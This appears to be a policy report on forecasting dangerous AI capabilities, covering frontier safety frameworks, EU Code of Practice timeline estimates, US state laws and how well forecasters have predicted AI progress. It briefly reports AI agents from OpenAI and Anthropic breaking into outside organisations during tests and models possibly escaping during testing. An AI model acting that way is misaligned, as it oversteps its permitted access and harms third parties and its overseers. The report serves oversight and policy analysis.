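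Microsoft runs general benchmarks during pretraining, after pretraining and before release, and treats strong results in areas such as reasoning and software engineering as a sign that a model needs a closer look. This assumes that dangerous skills rise with general ability, which is reasonable for choosing which models to test but gives little idea of how dangerous a model will be. NVIDIA gives a model an early rating based on its expected capability, use and autonomy, which determines how much scrutiny the model receives.

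Amazon and xAI act on measured results. xAI sets numerical limits, for example on how often a model may lie in a particular test. Such limits are easy to enforce, but they apply only to the model as tested. A developer that barely meets a limit has the same obligations as one that meets it comfortably, even though its next model is much more likely to fail.

### METR's template for smaller developers

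A smaller developer may never train a model near the frontier, and can't spend months on trials with experts. METR has written a template policy for such companies. Unlike the large developers' frameworks, it includes a forecast of how much compute it would take to cross a threshold. The developer can compare this figure with the compute planned for its run before spending anything.

Suppose a company forecasts that a model would need 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute to give dangerous help with biological weapons, and plans a training run of 10²⁴. It has a hundredfold margin and can reasonably put off expensive tests. But the margin shrinks as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, the compute needed falls to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. In a little over four years it would fall to 10²⁴, and the company could cross the threshold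 without a larger training run. The forecast therefore needs to be dated and regularly updated.

Post-training could use up the margin sooner. So could training on a stronger model's outputs, which gives a small model abilities that its own compute would not predict. But smaller developers usually have evidence that the leaders lacked. If a frontier model has already crossed a threshold and its developer has published an estimate of the compute, a smaller company has at least one real case to work from. A compute forecast seems a sensible way for such companies to decide when to begin testing, but it doesn't seem to justify skipping tests once a model looks strong.

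### Outside ratings and the case for flexibility

Two outside assessments in December 2025 gave the frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. The elements most often missing included capability thresholds at which a company would pause development and numerical limits on acceptable risk.

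The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers' wider safety practices in its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people. Both assessments depend on how much weight the graders gave each item, and a company with a well-written policy may still work carelessly. But the missing limits on risk matter for forecasting, because a company can't use a forecast of 5% to decide what to do unless it has said what probability of harm it would accept.

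Anthropic keeps its wording flexible partly for practical reasons. It found that specific methods went out of date as research advanced, and that tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers. For example, the company had promised the sixfold buffer without knowing how to measure it.

Anthropic gives competition as its other reason, arguing that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It therefore separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, notes that the company could always revise the policy, and that it said in earlier versions that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments.

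One critic, thezvi, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke commitments on which many people had based important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle. A flexible policy is also easiest to relax when following it becomes difficult. The timing looks bad, since Anthropic rewrote its thresholds in February 2026, just as it was becoming hard to rule out that its models had reached one of them. The later record is more favourable. Anthropic revised its definition of automated research in April and July, but still declared in November that it had met the threshold.

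The critics are right about the forecasting clause, because the practical case for flexibility doesn't apply to it. Anthropic had good reason not to fix a buffer or a list of tests years ahead. But staff could still choose their tests and methods under a rule that required them to write down a probability, a date and a planned response before each major model, and publish the result afterwards. The rule wouldn't require the company to pause while its rivals continued. It would take a few days of staff time per model and cause some embarrassment when the forecasts were wrong.

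## What laws, codes and governments ask to be told in advance

Anthropic dropped the forecasting clause from its own policy in February 2026, but it still has to forecast for the European Union. It has signed the EU's Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to estimate when one of their models will pass the next level of risk. Most other public rules require safety plans, tests or reports of accidents:

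| Rule | Status | Prediction required | Other main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Training compute, before the run | Tests, incident reports, security |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | When a model will pass the next risk tier | Tests during development, regular reports |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Voluntary | Risk before training, "as appropriate" | Public information about safety work |
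| California, SB 53 | Law | None among its main duties | Safety frameworks, incident reports |
| New York, RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | None among its main duties | Safety protocols, incident reports |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law from January 2027 | None among its main duties | Independent audits from 2028 |
| US federal framework, 2026 | Voluntary | None made public | Government access before release |

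### Estimating compute before a run

Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that is specific to the most capable models. The developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise them to estimate the total before the main pretraining run starts. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement of the Act on them.

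This forecast is easy because the developer controls most of what determines the outcome, but it can still be wrong if the developer forgets to count the later stages of training. A plan for 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs of pretraining is below the threshold, but another 3 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning would take the model over it. The Commission therefore expects developers below the threshold to keep tracking their actual and expected compute.

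A developer can also argue that its model will be too weak to pose systemic risk despite the compute, but it has to supply evidence. This should include any benchmark results it has achieved or forecast, for example from scaling laws. The procedure comes close to a full checkpoint because the Commission uses the forecast to decide whether the extra obligations apply. If the evidence later proves substantially incorrect, the developer has to notify again and can lose its exemption. A score far above the forecast would presumably count as such an error. The risk of losing the exemption matters because the developer has an obvious motive to predict a low score. But a frontier developer could hardly use this procedure, which is for models well behind the leaders.

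### The Code's timeline estimates

The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a harder forecast from frontier developers. Signatories must divide each major risk into measurable tiers, which are based mainly on what a model can do and work much like capability thresholds. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. For each risk, the company must estimate when it reasonably foresees having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

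The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution. It can draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made with other developers, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. After releasing a model, it must also use its best efforts to gather information that would improve the estimates.

A company whose best model is at tier 2 for biological risk could comply by writing that it expects to pass tier 2 "between early 2027 and late 2028", but nobody could score this forecast without knowing how confident the company was in the range. The company could instead give a 20% chance of passing tier 2 within six months and a 60% chance within a year. If it passed tier 2 after nine months, the Brier scores would be 0.04 and 0.16. The second version takes hardly any more work, and the Commission should ask for it.

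Companies also define their own tiers, so two companies with equally strong models can honestly give very different dates for reaching the next tier. A company that wants a distant date can set that tier high.

If a signatory to the Code can reasonably foresee that a model's risks will soon become unacceptable, it has to take measures to keep them acceptable before it proceeds, which may include adding safeguards, limiting access or holding the model back. But the Code, like OpenAI's first framework, sets no probability at which this duty starts. Companies can also describe the risk itself in words such as "moderate".

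Signatories to the Code run quick tests at trigger points during development and a full assessment before release. They can base the trigger points on time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, or the tools the model can use. They have to justify their choice, but the Code sets no interval like Anthropic's old fourfold rule.

Before release, a signatory also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It gives a rough outlook for the next six months, covering how the company plans to develop the model further, how more advanced models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add. Companies update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a stronger model is due within a month.

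None of the Code's ten commitments requires companies to compare their timeline estimates with what happened. The closest they come is a rule that safety margins must allow for progress after a test and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which a company can hardly know without checking some of its past assessments.

The AI Office could score companies' estimates itself. It receives every version of a company's framework, unredacted, within five business days of the company confirming it, along with a dated list of changes, so a company can't quietly rewrite an old estimate. The Code also requires every signatory to cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. If seven large developers each filed one estimate per risk, the Office would have 28, not far short of the 35 independent forecasts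 needed to detect a forecaster who states 20% when the true probability is 40%. But the estimates would be strongly correlated, so the Office would learn more about the industry's general bias than about any one company.

### Who has signed, and what the EU enforces

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, which covers the forecasts. Meta and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax were not on the list. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act, but the call for timeline estimates comes from the Code, so those companies can try to show that they manage risk in some other way.

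The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

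In October the Commission disclosed that it had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. The questions covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor use, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

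Forecasts are not among the topics disclosed so far, which is understandable because a break-in is more urgent than a vague timeline. But the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether that exemption covers models that escape during testing. The outcome could affect forecasting, since the most useful forecasts are about models still in development. If the exemption turns out to be broad, the Commission may have little power over what companies do with those models before release.

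The Commission also has few people to check estimates. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). They could score a few dozen estimates a year in little time, but they would need much longer to find out whether a company has put its model in the right tier.

### The Seoul commitments and American rules

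At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "as appropriate, before and during training". An assessment made before training has to be a forecast, because there is no model to test yet. The companies also promised to develop a model further only if they judged the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds. But the commitments are voluntary, and "as appropriate" lets each company decide whether to make the early assessment.

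California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes it as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen (2025), large developers must publish a safety framework, update it every year and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state. They must also publish transparency reports and tell the state about critical safety incidents. None of these duties requires a forecast of what the next model will be able to do, although a company could include one in its risk assessment.

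New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists its main duties as safety plans, transparency reports and incident disclosures, again with no forecasts. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that a new state office can write rules under the law, so New York might be able to ask for forecasts later without passing another law.

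Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could help if a company's own framework included forecasting, because the auditor could then ask to see the forecasts. Incident reports also help forecasters settle questions about real harm.

Under the federal government's June 2026 framework, developers can voluntarily give the government access to finished models up to 30 days before release, as Lawfare explains in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A month is enough for some tests but leaves officials little time to prepare for a bad result. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders can't tell whether officials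 also ask about future models.

### Sharing plans before training

Governments could ask for much more. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that companies share the following before a frontier run, either publicly or with trusted bodies such as their home governments:

- the expected start and end dates, and the expected compute
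- a description of the training data, including how much biological sequence data it contains
- the expected capability level, and whether it will come near any risk threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computing cluster is, who owns it and how the company will protect it
- who will test the model, and how many weeks they will have

With this information, testers could reserve staff for the right month, and police and cybersecurity agencies could prepare for misuse. The government could also hold companies to their promises more easily, because it would know if a company gave outside testers two weeks after saying they would have eight.

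Belfield argues that officials can check the figures against one another. Suppose a company plans to use 10²⁶ FLOPs in 90 days on a cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The cluster could perform almost 4 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. An official can then ask whether most of the chips will be doing something else or the run will be larger than the company has said.

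A false capability forecast is harder to catch this way, because compute is only a rough guide to what a finished model can do. Officials would need the results of the company's small runs as well as its compute budget.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, proposes in *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) that developers look for the smaller skills a model would need before it could do something dangerous, and rank them by how close they are to the danger. Developers would report each skill to a government AI safety institute as soon as they found it, before releasing the model. The institutes would alert one another and apply tighter security to reports of more dangerous skills, classifying those reports if necessary.

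This has a practical advantage over a forecast because a test can show whether a model has the skill today. But like Anthropic's early-warning marker for AI research, it works only if the easier skill comes first, and nobody has established that it does for most of the skills that matter. Developers could start by recording how long each skill preceded the next in past models, which would turn the ranking into an estimate of lead time.

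### Secrets, rivals and unverifiable estimates

Companies have reasonable objections to sharing their plans. A training run's dates and compute can reveal when a product will launch and what it costs to make, and a rival might speed up its own release in response. Details of a cluster's security could help an attacker. Belfield takes these concerns seriously but thinks the paperwork would be a small burden, since a company about to start an expensive run already has the information.

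His main answer is to give the full details only to governments. For example, a company could tell the public that its security meets its commitments, but tell only the government how. Under the Code, the AI Office similarly gets the complete framework, while companies remove sensitive commercial information from anything they publish. Confidential filing would also address Anthropic's concern about revealing its forecasts of automated research to competitors. Filings could still leak, but a leaked timeline would do much less harm than stolen weights.

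Belfield also thinks that giving information to the public or a government shouldn't raise competition-law concerns, whereas private exchanges between selected rivals might. The Code allows companies to make estimates together, but they would be safer sending separate estimates to the AI Office and letting it publish the median.

When a company files an estimate, an official can check only whether the reasoning is sensible and fits the other figures. Later, the estimate can be checked against whether the company has a model above the tier, which outside testers can help decide. Plans may change, and the Code accepts that information about future models may too. A company could use changed plans to excuse any bad forecast, so it should tie the estimate to a stated plan, such as a training run of a given size starting by June.

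The AI Office shouldn't fine companies for honest forecasts that turn out wrong, because companies would respond by giving ranges too wide to be useful. It could instead publish the forecasts after two years, alongside what happened, so that companies would know from the start that their forecasts would be checked.

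## How forecasters outside the labs have scored

Forecasters outside the AI companies already publish old forecasts beside the outcomes, as the AI Office could do for companies' estimates. Some are experts in subjects such as virology or machine learning, and others are superforecasters, generalists with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. Both groups have mostly underestimated AI's test scores. Their forecasts of what AI would do outside tests have sometimes been too high and sometimes too low.

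### A virology score that came years early

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Some months before April 2025, the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when a model would have a dangerous biological skill and how much the risk would rise when it did. Both forecasts would help a developer decide whether to build a safeguard.

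The median expert put the 2028 risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The institute then asked how this estimate would change under thirteen hypothetical AI results. In one, AI tested in early 2026 matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about how to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Given that result, the median expert raised the estimate to 1.5%.

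Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team on the virology test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while o3 scored 43.8%. A developer that planned its safeguard around the median forecast date would have started more than five years too late.

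The institute concludes that experts were underestimating what models could already do. That part of their error is easier to correct than an error about the future, because a developer can test its current model and show outside forecasters the scores before they make their forecasts.

Nobody can score the other half of the forecast, the rise in annual risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, because telling the two risks apart would take several hundred years of records. The rise also can't be attributed to the virology skill alone. AI matching top virologists by early 2026 would mean that AI was progressing faster than the experts expected, so they may also have been allowing for other abilities that would arrive by 2028.

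The estimates are still useful for choosing safeguards. In another scenario, AI has enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, and the median expert puts the annual risk of at least 100,000 deaths at 1.25%. The risk falls to 0.4% if AI companies keep their weights private and protect their models against jailbreaks, and if the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the full paper, calls this the more encouraging finding. The reduction of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer deaths a year on average. But a developer controls only the measures on its own models, so it can't count the whole benefit when it decides what to spend.

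### A laboratory trial that went the other way

Later in 2025 the institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about a trial that was already under way. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. In the trial, Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks and all the materials to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus in the cells. Half of the novices could use the internet, and the other half could use the internet and several AI models from summer 2025, some without their biosecurity safeguards.

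The forecasters predicted what share of each group would complete all three tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The percentages correspond to five people out of 76 and four out of 77. With so few successes, the true rate for the AI group could have been as high as about 13%. AI may therefore have helped somewhat, but the trial rules out the 27% that the median forecaster expected.

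The superforecasters predicted both success rates most accurately, and the virologists did worst. But the virologists came closest on the ratio between the two rates, which is what a developer measuring uplift cares about, and the superforecasters did worst. The virologists seem to have overestimated novices in general, perhaps because they do this work every day, but they expected AI to raise novices' success rate by a smaller proportion. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

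These models were from the same generation as o3. They could answer troubleshooting questions as well as the best virologists, but they did not measurably help beginners with lab work. A developer that forecasts only the test score would spot the danger early but could badly overestimate it. If it forecasts only the trial result, it might conclude that it has plenty of time, even though the next generation of models could do much better.

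Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, though 30 of them didn't change their estimates. The 65 forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, which raised their median estimate to 0.7%. A developer could use such a forecast to choose a response in advance, since it links a possible trial result to a change in estimated risk.

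The 0.3% is oddly low, because by the time this panel gave it, o3 had already met the condition under which the earlier experts had said 1.5%. The comparison is loose. The panels were different people, and the second question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage, though that should have made the figure higher if anything. Still, it is some evidence that people who say a test result would alarm them are less alarmed once it arrives, which is a good reason to write the response into the checkpoint beforehand.

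For a repeat of the trial in 2026, the forecasters' median estimate for the AI group was 7%, and half of the estimates were between 6% and 7.5%. The forecasters had moved their estimates almost all the way to the previous result. That may be too far, because models have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025.

### Forecasting a developer's own tests and ratings

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited its readers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people took part. Some of the questions asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its own models under its 2023 framework. The answers appear in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The last column adds Brier scores, where lower is better:

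| Risk | Change in level | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | None |

The average of the three scores is 0.26, and someone who answered 50% every time would have got 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the miss on weapons is informative. Many respondents argued that models would struggle to invent truly new threats, and Epoch AI thinks they were right. But a model could also reach the level by giving meaningful help to someone with basic training, and respondents were wrong not to expect that.

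A forecast of 30% might have been good enough for a developer. It is well above a 10% threshold for building a safeguard, so this "wrong" forecast would have led to the right decision. The virology forecast was less useful for this purpose because it gave a late date, and a manager who sees "after 2030" will probably do nothing. Anyone who asks for a date should ask for the year by which the chance reaches 10%, as well as the median year.

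The persuasion question failed because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. The other three also depended on OpenAI's judgement, so respondents had to forecast both what the models could do and what the company would say about them. Some respondents thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report an increase in risk.

A developer can avoid this by asking forecasters about its tests instead of its ratings. For Google DeepMind's 2024 paper on dangerous-capability evaluations, professional forecasters predicted when models would pass the company's tests. These are the closest of all the outside forecasts to a full checkpoint. The developer already runs the tests on each new model, so settling the forecasts takes almost no extra work. But a developer that replaces its tests every year can't settle the earlier forecasts unless it keeps running the old tests, with the same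 tools and number of attempts it allowed at the time.

### Benchmarks, revenue and mathematics

Forecasts of ordinary benchmarks are further from a safety decision, but there are many more of them. Some early ones come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats ranging from AI to nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers. This is how likely each group had thought the results that AI went on to achieve:

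| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off each time. In the same tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so their AI forecasts didn't simply reflect pessimism about technology. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

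The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its results, and the rest of AI Digest's survey, look like this:

| When and who | Question | Median forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025, AI Digest's readers | SWE-bench Verified (software problems), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Same | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
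| Same | OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Same | FrontierMath (very hard maths), end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Almost none |
| Same | RE-Bench (AI research, human expert = 1), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Almost none |
| Same | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Same | Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too high |
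| Late 2025, LEAP experts | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (programming), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too low |
| Spring 2026, LEAP experts | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3 h 6 min by May 8 | Not yet settled |

AI Digest's readers forecast the benchmarks well overall. Their worst miss was on Cybench, a hacking test and the benchmark closest to a dangerous capability. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave and found that some had judged the test hard without extending the trend in its scores, while others thought developers would avoid publishing high hacking scores. A developer's own staff could make either mistake when forecasting a dangerous capability.

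The readers' forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high by about as much as Pimpale and colleagues' high-elicitation forecast for January 2026 was. Several readers had reasoned that scores climb quickly to the ceiling once they pass the middle of the S-curve. But when Epoch AI checked, all models combined had solved only 87% of the problems, so a single model would have had to solve every one of those and more to score 88%.

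The survey gave respondents an outdated combined revenue figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. This explains only a small part of the error in the revenue forecast. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, but it grew 4.8-fold.

GPT-5.2 scored 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro soon after the survey closed in December 2025, matching the experts' median forecast for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about one time in twenty, and the question counts the best of many models, which makes a lucky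 score more likely. Progress since then makes luck an unlikely explanation, as *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) puts the best score at 53% by the end of 2025.

Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the LEAP panel, scored his own forecasts as well as other people's. In August 2025 he predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the panel predicted. Models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI Digest's readers had forecast the same benchmark almost exactly months earlier, so the information needed for a better forecast was available.

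Todd writes that models reached time horizons in April 2026 that most people had expected at the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* dates METR's measurement of Claude Mythos Preview to May 8, three days before the institute's survey closed. The model's time horizon was 3.1 hours, still slightly below the experts' forecast of 3.4 hours. That forecast will almost certainly prove too low, but by how much depends on models that METR has measured since.

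Mathematics produced the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous questions with $1 million prizes. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a wide gap between hard problems with known answers, such as those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea.

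He identifies two other mistakes in his earlier forecasts that are easy to repeat. After progress sped up in 2024, he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, in case the faster pace didn't last. He also judged gains at low scores as if progress followed a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% looks tiny, but on an S-curve it is about as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Dangerous-capability tests will often have scores this low just when a forecast would be most useful.

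### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a single story of how AI might develop, with dates and numbers, whereas most surveys collect separate answers to separate questions. In the story, AI takes over coding and then AI research, and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

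In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. In July they added that, with more data, it looked more like 75%. An event the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace, or 16 months at 75%.

Results varied widely around the average. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was forecast to reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, ahead of the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories gives a faster pace, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The writers preferred the lower figure, which makes their forecasts look less accurate, but they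 chose it after seeing the results.

The record on time horizons shows why forecasters should keep a sealed copy of the exact forecast. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of a curve they had published, which contained an error. A reader could call the forecast accurate or about 50% too fast, depending on which curve they use. They should use the published curve, because it is the one other people could have acted on.

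Part of this grading was out of date by the autumn. METR estimated in November that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical rate and guessed that around 80% of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR is right, AI's contribution is five months ahead of the story, which they describe as very unexpected. They now think that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027. As recently as August, the most bullish of them gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

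AI's effect on the speed of research is the question that matters most for a developer's decisions and the hardest to settle. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to cause a threefold acceleration. METR (2025) explains that no single benchmark could compare models fairly over such a period, so the question relied on how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' economic value. METR's own estimate for Anthropic is also imprecise, and it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

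### Do the errors share a direction?

Forecasts of test scores have erred mostly on the low side, but this doesn't mean that forecasters are always too slow or that a developer should bring every date forward. The record is lopsided partly because of when people checked the forecasts. A forecast that something will happen in 2030 can be shown to be too slow as early as 2026, but nobody can show that it was too fast until 2030 is over. The forecasts for the virology test, the Millennium problem and the long-range benchmarks could so far have been wrong only by being too slow.

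Questions with a fixed closing date are a fairer test of forecasters. On AI Digest's five benchmarks, the median forecast was clearly too low on two, too high on one and almost exact on two. These forecasters followed AI closely and expected it to move fast, and half of them thought machines would be able to do every human task by 2030. The broader panels did worse on similar questions, so the choice of forecasters affected accuracy. But within AI Digest's survey, people who expected the most powerful AI before 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

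The errors also have common causes. The same rapid improvement in language models produced all four AI results in the 2022 tournament, so the superforecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four. Multiplying their probabilities gives about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four results, but that calculation assumes the results were independent. Adding more benchmarks wouldn't have helped much, because the same improvement would have raised those scores too.

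There is good evidence that most forecasters missed one particular acceleration, but much weaker evidence that they will miss the next one. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows forecasters adjusting to the one they missed. After new time-horizon results, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A developer that moves forecasts earlier when they already include this kind of correction could be counting the same surprise twice.

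A safer adjustment is to widen the range. The top quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard by 2030, while the median expert expected 33%. A developer should often act on a 10% chance, so it needs to see the high forecasts, which a published median leaves out.

On questions other than benchmark scores, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help novices in the laboratory and how concerned the public would be about technology, and they underestimated AI revenue. Epoch AI suggests that they had less good data to extrapolate from on these questions than on benchmarks. Forecasters will have the same problem with most of the harms a developer worries about.

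### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

For the four AI results from 2022, experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and superforecasters gave 9.7%. In the laboratory trial, superforecasters predicted the success rates more accurately than both kinds of expert. Over all 38 settled questions in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters scored almost the same. In LEAP, the two groups' forecasts are also close on most questions, and where they disagree, experts usually expect more progress. One exception is the median year for an 80% time horizon of eight hours, which was 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts.

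A developer should therefore ask some of each, and combining their forecasts helps more than choosing between them. In the 2022 tournament, the median of all forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. But the median did not clearly beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters were less accurate than that rule and also less accurate than one that assumed nothing would change.

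The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these rules suited many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmark scores change quickly, and "no change" would have been a terrible forecast for FrontierMath. Still, a trend line is easy to produce and should be recorded next to the panel's forecast, so that the developer can check whether the panel is more accurate.

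Past accuracy is also of limited help in deciding whom to believe about disasters. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100.

### AI systems as forecasters

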